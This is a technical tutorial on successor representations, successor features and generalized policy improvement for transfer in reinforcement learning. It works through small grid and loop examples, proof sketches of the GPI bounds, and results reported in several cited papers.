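# Successor features, generalized policy improvement and zero-shot transfer in reinforcement learning

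## Tasks, value functions and the successor representation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Usually a designer fixes one reward before training and trains the agent until it collects a lot of that reward. If the designer then changes the reward, much of the training has to be repeated, even though the rest of the environment is the same. A robot arm that can push a block to the left has presumably learned a lot about how blocks move, but in a form that helps little with pushing the block to the right.

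Successor features, generalized policy improvement and forward-backward representations let an agent learn what its behaviour leads to separately from how much each outcome is worth, so those values can be supplied later as an input. The most ambitious version is called zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) defines it as training without rewards so that, once someone specifies a reward, the agent can produce a good policy at once, with no further learning or planning. The paper traces the existing proposals to the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993). The successor representation is a table of how often a policy will visit each state from a given starting point, with later visits discounted.

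### States, policies and values

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ in [0, 1) gives later rewards less weight.

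In this setting, a task is a choice of reward function with everything else held fixed. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) use the word this way in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, and give the example of a producer whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods vary a lot. New prices make a new task because they change the reward function but not how the production line works.

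A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its Q-function gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁ is the state the agent enters right after taking action a in state s, and E is the expectation over all random outcomes. By convention throughout, the agent receives reward on entering a state, so it gets none for its starting state unless it returns there.

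Authors differ on whether the starting state counts as the first visit, and their formulas differ slightly as a result. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) counts it. For rewards that depend only on the state, the total discounted reward under this convention is r(s) + γQ(s, a). Since r(s) is the same for every action in s, the ranking of the actions does not change.

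Policy evaluation means computing the Q-function of a given policy. The main tool is the Bellman equation, which splits the long sum into its first term and the rest:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s′) + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. An agent can solve this equation directly if it has the transition probabilities. It can also nudge its estimate of the left side towards the right side after each step it takes, which is the method of temporal-difference learning.

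Once the agent has a policy's Q-function, it can look for a better policy by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Barreto and colleagues credit Richard Bellman with the theorem that this "greedy" policy is never worse than the original. Suppose some action has a higher Q-value than the original policy's choice. By the definition of Q, taking that action once and then following the old policy gives a higher expected return than following the old policy throughout. The agent can make the same kind of swap at the next state, and at every state after that, without lowering the expected return, until it is following the greedy policy. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so an agent that alternates evaluation and improvement must eventually reach an optimal one.

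A three-state environment shows the problem with this. The states form a loop, 1→2→3→1, with a single action in each. Entering state 2 gives a reward of 7, and γ = 0.5. An agent that starts in state 1 enters state 2 on its first step, then on its fourth, its seventh and so on, and each visit is worth an eighth of the one before. The value of state 1 is therefore 7 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …) = 8. From state 3 the agent reaches state 2 one step later, so the value is 4. From state 2 it has to go all the way round the loop, so the value is 2.

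### What survives a change of reward

If the reward of 7 moves from state 2 to state 3, the correct values for states 1, 2 and 3 become 4, 8 and 2, but the agent still has 8, 2 and 4 in memory. Every entry is wrong, and the stored values don't show how to correct them, because each Q-value records only a total. For example, a value of 8 at state 1 could come from a reward of 7 on state 2, 14 on state 3 or 28 on state 1.

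Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe this as a problem of locality. A local change, such as a new reward in one state, changes the value of every state from which the agent would eventually get there, so the agent has to relearn each of those stored values.

A world model does not have this problem. It is a learned predictor of the next state given the current state and action. It does not depend on reward, so its predictions about the loop stay correct when the reward moves. But a world model contains no values, so the agent must still work out what to do by planning, and must plan again for each new reward. Planning can require a lot of computation. The crudest method simulates many possible futures and averages the rewards, and Carvalho and colleagues point out that the number of simulations it needs grows exponentially with their length.

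Value iteration is a better method. It sweeps repeatedly over all states and applies the Bellman equation using the best action instead of the policy's action. Each sweep takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, that is a billion steps per sweep. Tree search takes less computation because it looks ahead only from the current state, and it has worked very well in games such as Go. However, the agent still has to search before it can act.

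The model also has to stay accurate over long periods. Touati and Ollivier (2021) observed in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that generating accurate trajectories over long time ranges had proven difficult. Murphy (2024), in the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, raises a related concern about models that predict one step at a time. It is often useful to predict whether an event will happen, such as a car pulling out in front, even though its exact timing is hard to predict and mostly unimportant. Ideally, one could predict the event without simulating everything before it.

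The successor representation is a compromise between stored values, which are fast to use but tied to one reward, and a world model, which works with any reward but is slow to use.

### The visit table

The successor representation M replaces the reward in the definition of Q with a counter. Pick a state x and count 1 each time the agent enters it, discounting as before:

M(s, a, x) = E[ 1{s₁ = x} + γ 1{s₂ = x} + γ² 1{s₃ = x} + … ]

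The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In the three-state loop there is only one action, so the table needs just one row for each starting state:

| Start | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2/7 | 8/7 | 4/7 |
| State 2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 8/7 |
| State 3 | 8/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The first row comes from the same sum as before. The agent enters state 2 with weights 1, 1/8, 1/64, …, which add up to 8/7. It enters state 3 one step later, so those weights add up to half as much, 4/7. It returns to state 1 one step after that, which halves the total again to 2/7. Each row adds up to 2 because the agent enters exactly one state at each step and the discounts 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to 2.

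No reward has appeared so far. When one does, the agent multiplies each state's visits by that state's reward and adds up the products:

Q(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) r(x), or in matrix form Q = Mr

From state 1, a reward of 7 is worth 2 if it is placed at state 1, 8 at state 2 and 4 at state 3. A reward of 7 at state 3 combined with a penalty of 7 at state 2 is worth 4 − 8 = −4. The agent can compute these values without learning anything new or running a simulation.

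The formula works because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Doubling the reward doubles the value, and the value of the sum of two rewards is the sum of their values. Touati and Ollivier build their own method on this fact. The value of the best policy, however, is not linear in the reward. If an agent has time to reach only one of two rooms, and each room holds a prize of 1, the best policy earns 1 when only one of the prizes counts as reward, and still earns 1, not 2, when both do.

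For a finite state space there is also a closed formula. Let P be the matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state, holding the transition probabilities. Let Pπ be the square matrix of transitions from state to state when the policy π chooses the actions. The chances of being in each state after one step are in P, after two steps in PPπ, after three in PPπ². Discounting and adding gives a geometric series:

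M = P + γPPπ + γ²PPπ² + … = P(I − γPπ)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Carvalho and colleagues call the result a compilation of the transition matrix: the individual steps are gone and only their accumulated effect remains. Under the other convention, which counts the starting state, the corresponding state-to-state table is (I − γPπ)⁻¹, and the row for state 1 in the loop would read 8/7, 4/7, 2/7.

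An agent rarely has P to begin with, and inverting a large matrix is slow anyway. Fortunately M obeys a Bellman equation of its own, with the counter in the place of the reward:

M(s, a, x) = E[ 1{s′ = x} + γ M(s′, a′, x) ]

Touati and colleagues abbreviate this to M = P + γPπM, where Pπ must now mean the transitions between state-action pairs. In the loop, the row for state 1 should equal one visit to state 2 plus half the row for state 2. This gives 2/7, 1 + 1/7 and 4/7, which matches the table.

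This equation lets an agent learn M from experience the same way it learns values, as Dayan proposed. Suppose the agent starts with a table of zeros and, at every step, overwrites the row of the state it just left with the right-hand side of the equation. In a random environment, it would move the row only part of the way, to average out the noise. The first time the agent leaves state 1, the row becomes 0, 1, 0. The second time it becomes 0, 1, 0.5, and the third time 0.25, 1.125, 0.5. The exact values are roughly 0.286, 1.143 and 0.571, so the row is close after three updates. Each step also updates the predictions for every x at once, whereas an agent that learns ordinary values from a rare reward may wander for a long time before it has anything to learn from.

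Dayan's stated concern was generalization between states. Two squares on either side of a long wall are neighbours on the map, but an agent should not treat them alike, since they lead to different places. Two states have similar rows in M when they lead to similar future states. Neuroscientists also use the successor representation as a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation.

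According to Murphy, the successor representation combines the computational advantages of model-free methods with the flexibility of model-based ones. In an environment with 10,000 states and 10 actions, scoring all the actions in the current state takes 100,000 multiplications, while a single sweep of value iteration takes a billion steps. However, the full table requires storing a billion entries.

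This flexibility is also limited to changes in rewards. Suppose the way from state 3 back to state 1 closes, so the agent stays in state 3 forever after reaching it. A world model needs one correction, but all nine entries in the visit table change. The row for state 1 becomes 0, 1, 1, and the other two rows become 0, 0, 2. A local change in transitions can therefore alter many entries in the visit table, just as a local change in rewards can alter many stored Q-values.

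### One table describes one policy

The more serious limitation for transfer to new tasks is that M depends on the policy. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two policies from the same starting point in a small maze. The discounted visits to a certain state on the shortest path to the goal come to 0.16 under a policy that moves at random and 0.66 under the optimal policy for reaching the goal.

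The table re-evaluates the old policy under a new reward, but it does not give the best policy for that reward. Suppose the reward of 7 is in state 1, and the agent in the loop could also choose to stay there. The table correctly gives 2 as the value of going round the loop, but staying in state 1 forever is worth 7 × 2 = 14.

The agent can still use its table here. If M has a row for the action "stay", that row describes staying once and then going round the loop from then on, with 8/7 discounted visits to state 1 and a value of 8. Since 8 is more than 2, one step of policy improvement picks the right action, though it underestimates that action's value. Carvalho and colleagues similarly argue that after a change of reward, values from the old table are not exactly right but are usually a good first guess.

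The guess does not always help. In a variant of the example, state 1 has an exit to a new state 4 in place of the option of staying. From state 4, one action leads back to state 1 and another leads to state 5, which holds the reward of 7 and leads back to state 1. Under the stored policy, the agent goes round the loop, and from state 4 it returns to state 1. It therefore never gets from state 1 to state 5, whichever action it takes first, so both actions in state 1 have a value of exactly 0. The improvement step corrects the choice in state 4 but gives no basis for changing the choice in state 1.

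The agent finds that the side exit has a value of 3.5 only when it evaluates this corrected policy. A second improvement then produces the best policy, the cycle 1→4→5→1, which is worth 4 from state 1. But the second evaluation requires either a second table or more planning or learning for this particular reward, which is work the first table was meant to avoid.

An agent can do better by keeping tables for several policies and combining them, or by learning one function that covers a whole family of policies. Either way, it first has to deal with the size of the table. A billion entries for 10,000 states is already unwieldy, and a robot whose joint angles vary continuously has infinitely many states, most of which it will never visit twice. The successor measure extends the table to such spaces by counting visits to regions, while successor features count something coarser than states.

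## Successor features: predicting features and weighting them by reward

The visit table has an entry for every state, which is far more than most tasks need. If only apples and berries earn a reward, an agent can predict how many of each it will collect without predicting which squares it will cross. Barreto and colleagues called such predictions successor features.

### The factorization

The method assumes that rewards have a certain form. At each step the agent measures d numbers, the base features φ, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

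r(s′) = φ(s′)·w = φ₁(s′)w₁ + φ₂(s′)w₂ + … + φ_d(s′)w_d

The reward weights w say how much each base feature is worth, so they define the task. In general φ can also depend on the previous state and the action, but features of the state just entered are enough to show how the method works. Putting the weighted sum into the definition of the Q-function gives

Q(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁)·w + γ φ(s₂)·w + γ² φ(s₃)·w + … ]

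The weights are the same at every step and do not depend on chance, so they can move outside the expectation:

Q(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γ φ(s₂) + γ² φ(s₃) + … ]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

The vector ψ holds the successor features. Its first entry is the expected discounted sum of the first base feature under the policy, and so on for the rest. Each entry is therefore what the Q-function would be if that feature were the reward, which means that ψ obeys the usual Bellman equation with φ in the place of reward:

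ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s′) + γ ψ(s′, a′) ]

Ordinary temporal-difference learning can train ψ from this equation, with a vector of errors instead of a single error. The action a′ is the one the evaluated policy would take in s′, even if the agent takes a different one, so the agent can learn ψ for one policy from data collected with another.

Finding w is easier, because the agent doesn't have to predict the future. It picks the w that minimizes the average of (r − φ(s′)·w)² over the rewards it has observed, which is a standard regression. If the features count apples and berries and the rewards have no noise, one apple and one berry are enough to determine w. If the agent has never encountered a berry, though, it can't determine the berry's weight from its data.

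The successor representation is the special case with one base feature per state, equal to 1 when the agent enters that state and 0 otherwise (a "one-hot" code). Then ψ(s, a) is a row of the visit table, w lists the rewards of all the states, and ψ·w is the same sum as before.

Other features can be much more compact. In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent moves through four rooms that contain 12 objects of three classes and a goal. The agent may have picked up any subset of the objects, so there are 4,096 possible situations for each position in the rooms. But the reward depends only on the class of the object the agent touches and whether it has reached the goal, so four features are enough. The function ψ still takes the whole situation as input, but it outputs only four numbers for each action.

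### Two policies on a small map

An example map has five places, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. From the start S, the agent can enter P, which is empty, or B, which holds a berry and ends the episode. From P it can enter A, which holds an apple, or go back to S. From A it can leave, which also ends the episode, or enter C, which is empty. From C it can leave or enter B. The two base features count apples and berries.

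Policy 1 is optimal for w = (1, −1), where apples are good and berries are bad. It goes from S to P, takes the apple and leaves. Leaving from A is worth the same as leaving from C, and the policy breaks ties towards leaving. Policy 2 is optimal for w = (0, 1), where only berries affect the reward. It goes straight from S to B, and from P it goes back to S because this is the shortest way to the berry. From A it goes through C to B.

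| Move | ψ under policy 1 | ψ under policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S to P | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
| S to B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| P to A | (1, 0) | (1, 0.81) |
| P to S | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.9) |
| A to C | (0, 0) | (0, 0.9) |
| C to B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Each row describes making the move once and following the policy from then on. In the first row, the agent finds nothing in P. Policy 1 takes it to the apple one step later, so the apple counts 0.9. Policy 2 takes it back to S and then to the berry, two steps after P, so the berry counts 0.9² = 0.81.

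If the weights change to w = (2, 1), an apple is worth two berries. Entering P from S is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under policy 1 and 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 under policy 2. The agent computes both values from the stored numbers, without taking any new steps on the map.

However, the best route for these weights is to take the apple and then continue through C to the berry. This is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.729 × 1 = 2.529. Neither policy follows this route from S, so neither set of successor features gives its value. The agent can still find the route with generalized policy improvement, which chooses among the actions of both policies in each state.

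### What the agent has to relearn

If only the rewards change, the agent needs to relearn only w to evaluate its old policy. Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a grid maze that the agent saw as raw pixels. After training, they raised the goal's reward from 1 to 3 and updated only w. The value estimate at the far corner of the maze adjusted quickly. This is an easy case because the goal did not move.

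Like the visit table, ψ describes a single policy, and a new reward often changes which policy is best. On the fruit map, going from w = (1, −1) to w = (0, 1) changes the best policy's successor features for entering P from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.81). In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) give a similar counterexample and conclude that an old ψ can only be a starting point for learning the new one.

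In their experiments, an agent with a single ψ had to reach a goal that kept moving around a 10×10 grid. Starting from the old ψ helped considerably when the goal moved by one cell at a time. When the goal rotated through the four corners, the agent needed 34.5 steps per episode on average, against 99.5 for an agent with ordinary Q-values. Both agents went back to random exploration after each move. In another run, the agent with ψ took a constant 30% of its actions at random. It learned to reach the first corner but hit the limit of 200 steps when the goal moved to a different one.

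If the dynamics change, ψ has to change, just as the visit table does, but w can stay the same. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, studied gradual changes in the dynamics, such as floors that become more or less slippery and simulated bodies whose mass drifts. Their agents had to adapt through φ and ψ, because w does not track the drift. The agents performed best when they kept several copies of the parameters of ψ, some changing fast and some slowly, that influenced one another. The technique helped less when they applied it to Q-values.

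*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) treats the dynamics the way successor features treat rewards, by assuming that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features. The second weight vector, p, might stand for friction or wind. The value then becomes pᵀτw, where the matrix τ replaces ψ. If p differs from the dynamics used for the stored policy, the formula is exact only for the first transition, though the paper bounds the resulting error. On grid tasks with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, the agent's policy accuracy was 93.6%, against 86.7% for a baseline that generalizes only over rewards.

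### Learning the features as well

A designer can easily write down features that count fruit, but an agent that sees only camera images needs a way to turn pixels into features, which a neural network can learn. In Kulkarni and colleagues' system, one part of the network compresses the image into φ, a second part predicts ψ from φ, and the weights w predict the reward from φ. Another part reconstructs the image from φ, so that φ keeps enough information to tell states apart. Training alternates between updating φ, w and the reconstruction part, and updating ψ with φ held fixed. The agent did about as well as DQN, a standard deep network for Q-values, in the grid maze and in a 3D map from the game *Doom*.

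Holding φ fixed in the second step matters. If the error in the Bellman equation for ψ could also change φ, the network would be minimizing

‖φ(s′) + γ ψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)‖²

by adjusting both functions, and there is a trivial way to bring this to zero. The network can make φ and ψ constant, with φ = (1 − γ)ψ. For γ = 0.9, setting every entry of φ to 1 and every entry of ψ to 10 gives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The predictions are then perfect but useless. An apple, a berry and an empty floor all have the same features, so no choice of w can give them different rewards. This failure is known as representation collapse.

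Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2018), in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, described the case where φ becomes zero everywhere and warned that sparse rewards make it especially likely. Until the agent sees a nonzero reward, φ = 0 also predicts every reward correctly, so the regression for w does not prevent this. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, proved that φ can collapse to any constant, not only zero. They observed the collapse in a simple two-room environment, where the successor features of different states came to point in almost the same direction during training.

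Blocking the error in ψ from changing φ removes the direct cause of collapse, but φ then needs another training signal. Machado and colleagues also trained their network to predict the next screen. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, the full agent averaged 1,395 points, compared with 100 without screen prediction. The agent also used the size of ψ to compute an exploration bonus, and without ψ and this bonus it averaged 399. The low score without screen prediction could therefore come from worse exploration as much as from collapsed features.

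A network trained to predict or redraw images may learn visual details that don't matter for acting. Some methods instead add a penalty that pushes the average of φφᵀ over the data towards the identity matrix, so that the features vary independently. The penalty discourages a constant φ, which gives a matrix of rank one, far from the identity when there are two or more features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) combines this penalty with predicting the next state's features instead of its pixels. On three datasets of expert behaviour, the combination gave the highest average return of the training objectives compared. Such feature learners matter most when the later tasks are unknown in advance.

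A designer who has some training tasks can use their rewards to learn the features. In their original four-room experiment, Barreto and colleagues fitted φ to the rewards of the first 20 tasks and only then started learning ψ. The agent with learned features reached good performance sooner than the agent with the exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned features were active almost everywhere and so provided more signal for learning ψ.

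Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, found that learning both at once was unstable. They trace this to a circular dependency, in which the targets for ψ change whenever φ changes, and ψ determines the behaviour that produces the data for φ. They solved this by using the rewards of the training tasks as the base features. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary Q-function, which the agent can train on actual rewards instead of on its own changing features. The features cannot collapse, because the environment fixes the targets. With enough different training tasks, any reward that is a weighted sum of the original features can still be written as a weighted sum of the training rewards.

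Chua and colleagues dropped the separate error for ψ. They trained φ and ψ only through the error in the Q-value ψ·w, and fitted w by predicting rewards while holding φ fixed. Constant features no longer give zero error, because the rewards vary. In mazes and simulated running tasks, the method matched or beat agents that reconstructed images or used the independence penalty.

However, successor features can be wrong and still give the correct value. With w = (1, −1), the true successor features (0.9, 0) and the wrong ones (1.9, 1) both give a value of 0.9, and their values differ only when the weights change. Chua and colleagues argue that minimizing their two errors also minimizes the usual error for ψ, and they decoded visit tables from the learned ψ with low error. But their agents kept learning after each change of task, so the returns show fast relearning, not immediate re-evaluation.

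### How restrictive is a weighted sum?

Barreto and colleagues point out that any reward satisfies r = φ·w if the reward itself is one of the features. With φ₁ = r, the weights are (1, 0, …, 0). But ψ₁ is then the Q-function for that reward, which the agent must already have learned. If a reward first comes up after training, adding it as a feature means learning a new Q-function, which successor features were supposed to avoid. One-hot features cover every possible reward on states, but they require the full visit table again.

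A short list of features will therefore fit some rewards only approximately. If φ·w is off by at most ε in every state, then ψ·w is off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), which is ten times ε for γ = 0.9. In practice, the error can have little effect on performance. In a 3D room with four types of objects, Barreto and colleagues gave an agent features that could represent only rewards that were equal for the third and fourth types. They then tested it on tasks where the two rewards differed. Performance dropped in some of the tasks, but the effect was generally not strong.

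The assumption also allows rewards that are nonlinear in the state, because the reward only has to be linear in the features, and the features can be any function of the state. Suppose a car should drive at a speed v close to some target a, with the reward −(v − a)² = −v² + 2av − a². This is a weighted sum of v², v and 1, so these three features are enough for every target. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) uses the bell curve exp(−(v − a)²) as its example instead, and no finite set of features can represent that reward for all targets.

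With v as the only feature, the errors can be very large. A policy that always drives at 50 has the same ψ as one that picks 0 or 100 at random at each step, because both average 50. If the target is 50, the first policy gets the highest reward at every step and the second gets almost nothing.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda propose to store the discounted number of times each feature value will occur, instead of the discounted sum of the values. This works like a visit table, but for feature values instead of states, and it can evaluate any reward that depends on the features. In their experiments, agents using this method collected more than twice as much reward as agents with ordinary successor features when the rewards were strongly non-linear, and about the same amount when the rewards were nearly linear. However, the agent has to learn a whole distribution instead of a few sums.

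Some goals are not sums of per-step rewards. For example, an agent making fruit salad needs both an apple and a berry. A policy that flips a coin at the start of each episode and then collects only an apple or only a berry gets an average of half an apple and half a berry per episode, but it never makes a salad. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes between applying a criterion to each step, to each episode's total and to the average total over many episodes. If the criterion is a weighted sum, the same policy is best in all three cases, but for other criteria the best policies can differ. Successor features contain only the average totals, so they cannot show that the coin-flipping policy fails in every episode.

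## Generalized policy improvement: combining stored policies on a new task

With successor features, an agent can compute what each of its stored policies would earn on a new task. The simplest way to use these values is to pick the best policy at the start and follow it throughout. On the fruit map with w = (2, 1), the agent would then follow policy 1, which earns 1.8 from S, rather than policy 2, which earns 1. With generalized policy improvement (GPI), the agent instead compares the stored policies again in every state, so it finds the best route, which begins like policy 1, ends like policy 2 and earns 2.529.

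### The rule

Barreto and colleagues introduced GPI together with successor features. For stored policies 1 to n, the agent computes Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a)·w for every policy i and every action a, and then acts according to

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

where "argmax" stands for the action that gives the highest value. The agent takes this action, but it doesn't commit to the policy that the value came from. In the next state it makes the whole comparison again.

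On the fruit map with w = (2, 1), the values are:

| State | Move | Value under policy 1 | Value under policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | to P | 1.8 | 0.81 |
| S | to B | 1 | 1 |
| P | to A | 2 | 2.81 |
| P | to S | 1.62 | 0.9 |
| A | to C | 0 | 0.9 |
| A | leave | 0 | 0 |
| C | to B | 1 | 1 |
| C | leave | 0 | 0 |

The highest value in S is 1.8, so the agent moves to P. From there it goes to A for the apple, then through C to the berry, earning the full 2.529. The highest value in P is policy 2's value for moving to A, even though policy 2 itself would turn back to S. This is possible because successor features also cover actions that a policy would not choose, and from A policy 2 continues to the berry.

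Ordinary improvement on either policy alone misses this route. With only policy 1, the agent reaches the apple, but moving on to C then has a value of 0 because policy 1 would leave from there. Leaving from A also has a value of 0, so the agent has no reason to continue and ends with 1.8. With only policy 2, moving from S to P has a value of 0.81 because policy 2 would turn back, so the agent goes straight to the berry and earns 1.

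GPI can select an action that none of the stored policies would take. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left for three apples, right for three berries, or straight for two of each, and the episode then ends. One stored policy is for apples and goes left, and the other is for berries and goes right. If each apple and each berry is worth 1, going straight is worth 4 under either policy, while going left or right is worth 3, so GPI goes straight.

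Computing the value of a policy under many different rewards is called generalized policy evaluation. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) stresses that this step is separate from GPI, which works with Q-values from any source. But GPI is only attractive if the Q-values take little computation to obtain. As Barreto and colleagues point out, an agent that had to re-evaluate n old policies from scratch could use the same computation for n rounds of ordinary improvement on the new task. With successor features, it only has to find w and compute one weighted sum per policy and action. For 10 policies, 4 actions and 4 features, this takes 160 multiplications per step.

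The amount of computation still grows with the number of stored policies. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore propose a strict standard for zero-shot methods, "instant extraction", which rules out searching through stored policies because it requires that the computation needed to obtain a policy not depend on how many behaviours the agent has stored.

### The first theorem: no worse than any stored policy

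If the Q-values are exact, the GPI policy earns at least as much as every stored policy, from every state. To see why, let Qmax(s, a) be the highest of the values Qᵢ(s, a). Suppose the agent takes action a, makes its next choice by GPI, and then follows whichever stored policy gave the highest value. Its expected return is

E[ r(s′) + γ max_b Qmax(s′, b) ]

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, makes one GPI choice in the next state s′, and then follows the stored policy that gave that choice its highest value. For any stored policy i, the expected return is at least E[ r(s′) + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′) ], where a′ is the action policy i would take in s′. By the Bellman equation, this bound equals Qᵢ(s, a), so one GPI choice never lowers the return below that of the best stored policy. The same argument applies to each further GPI choice. After k choices, following a stored policy affects only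 the part of the return discounted by γᵏ. As k grows, this part shrinks to zero and the expected return approaches the value of using GPI at every step, so that value is also at least Qᵢ(s, a).

In practice the agent has only estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the agent may overrate a bad action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so each choice can cost up to 2ε. Adding up the discounted losses gives the theorem that Barreto and colleagues proved:

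Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9, the penalty is 20ε, so an error of 0.1 on the fruit map could reduce the return by 2, which is most of the best route's return. Ordinary policy improvement has the same penalty, so taking a maximum over many policies does not change the formula. However, ε must be at least as large as the worst error in any stored policy, so one badly learned policy is enough to make it large.

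If one stored policy has the highest values everywhere, GPI is the same as ordinary policy improvement. This is usually the case when an agent improves its policy on a single task, because the latest version is the best. GPI is more useful when the reward changes and old policies become good in different states.

The theorem also assumes that the dynamics stay the same and that only one agent makes decisions, as *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) points out. Two robots meeting in a corridor might each have a policy for passing on the left and another for passing on the right. Either policy works if both robots follow it, but if each robot applies GPI separately, they may choose different policies and collide. Nikulski and colleagues derived a version of the guarantee for changed dynamics, with a loss that grows with the mismatch in transition probabilities.

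### The second theorem: distance to the nearest trained task

The first theorem compares GPI with the stored policies, which may all be bad at the new task. A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy. Suppose each stored policy j is optimal for some reward weights wⱼ, and let φmax be the greatest length of the feature vector φ. Then, for a new task w,

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φmax minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

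where Q* is the value of the optimal policy for w. The loss is small if the agent has already trained on a similar task.

The proof starts by bounding the difference between the rewards of tasks w and wⱼ, which is at most δ = φmax‖w − wⱼ‖ at any step. The optimal value therefore differs between the two tasks by at most δ/(1 − γ), and so does the value of policy j. This means that policy j's value on the new task is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the optimal value. By the first theorem, GPI does no worse than policy j, apart from the error term.

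So the bound, without its error term, already holds for an agent that follows the nearest stored policy, and it does not reflect any benefit from combining policies. The bound can also be too loose to be informative. On the fruit map, the new weights (2, 1) are at a distance of 2 from (0, 1), the nearer of the two trained tasks. With φmax = 1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem allows a loss of 40 on a map where the best route earns 2.529 and the actual loss from S is zero.

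Distance between weights is a poor measure of how much the best behaviour changes. Policy 2 is just as good for w = (0, 10) as for w = (0, 1), but the bound treats these as very different tasks. Barreto and colleagues note that an agent could in principle get a guarantee for every task by training on enough weight vectors. To guarantee a loss below 1 in the setting above, every possible w would have to be within 0.05 of a trained one. If each weight ranges from −1 to 1, a regular grid would need 841 policies for two features and 2.56 million for four.

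### Tests with changing rewards

Barreto and colleagues gave agents a sequence of 250 tasks in their four-room environment. Every 20,000 steps, they drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each of the three classes of objects, while the goal was always worth 1. When the task changed, the agent received a signal, stored its current ψ and began to learn another. It chose its actions by using GPI over the whole collection.

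One baseline was Q-learning that started afresh on every task. The other was probabilistic policy reuse, which also keeps all old policies. At the start of each episode, it picks one of them, favouring those that have scored well on the current task, and mixes that policy's actions with those of the policy it is learning. GPI can switch policies at every step. The agents with GPI had more than twice the average return of policy reuse, which had about twice that of Q-learning.

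Since successor features help even without GPI, Barreto and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPI switched off. The agent still carried its latest ψ to each new task and initially outperformed policy reuse. Later the two performed equally well, while the agent with GPI stayed ahead of both. This is good evidence that most of the lasting gain came from combining policies. But all the agents kept learning throughout each task, so the returns do not measure zero-shot performance.

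The method also tolerated imperfect features. In one variant, the researchers added 15 worthless objects, which gave the agent six more features to predict, and applied random noise to all the features. Performance declined gradually as they increased the noise.

A second experiment, with a simulated two-joint robot arm, tested tasks that the agent had never trained on. The arm had to move its tip to one of 12 target positions, but the agent trained on only four of them, for 200,000 steps each. As it learned to reach one target, its performance also improved on all the others, including the eight test targets. However, the base features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had to know the test targets in advance, and the agent learned to predict its distance from them during training.

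### Rewards outside the span of the features

Both experiments used rewards that were weighted sums of the features, or close to it. In their 2018 paper, which used the rewards of the training tasks as features, Barreto and colleagues extended the second theorem to arbitrary rewards. Let r be the true reward, r̂ a weighted sum of the features that approximates it, and rⱼ the reward for which policy j is optimal. If the agent applies GPI as though r̂ were the reward, its loss is at most

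2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − r̂‖ + minⱼ ‖r̂ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

where ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any state and action. The last two terms are the same as before, with a distance between rewards in place of a distance between weights. The first is the price of using the wrong reward. It appears with a factor of 2 because the mistake can affect both the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent actually follows.

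They tested the method in their 3D room, which the agent saw only through first-person images of 84 × 84 pixels. The room contained five TVs, five balls, five hats and five balloons. The agent picked up any object it touched, and another of the same type appeared elsewhere. Each episode lasted one minute. The agent trained on four tasks, each with a reward for one type of object, and then faced nine test tasks with positive rewards, negative rewards or both.

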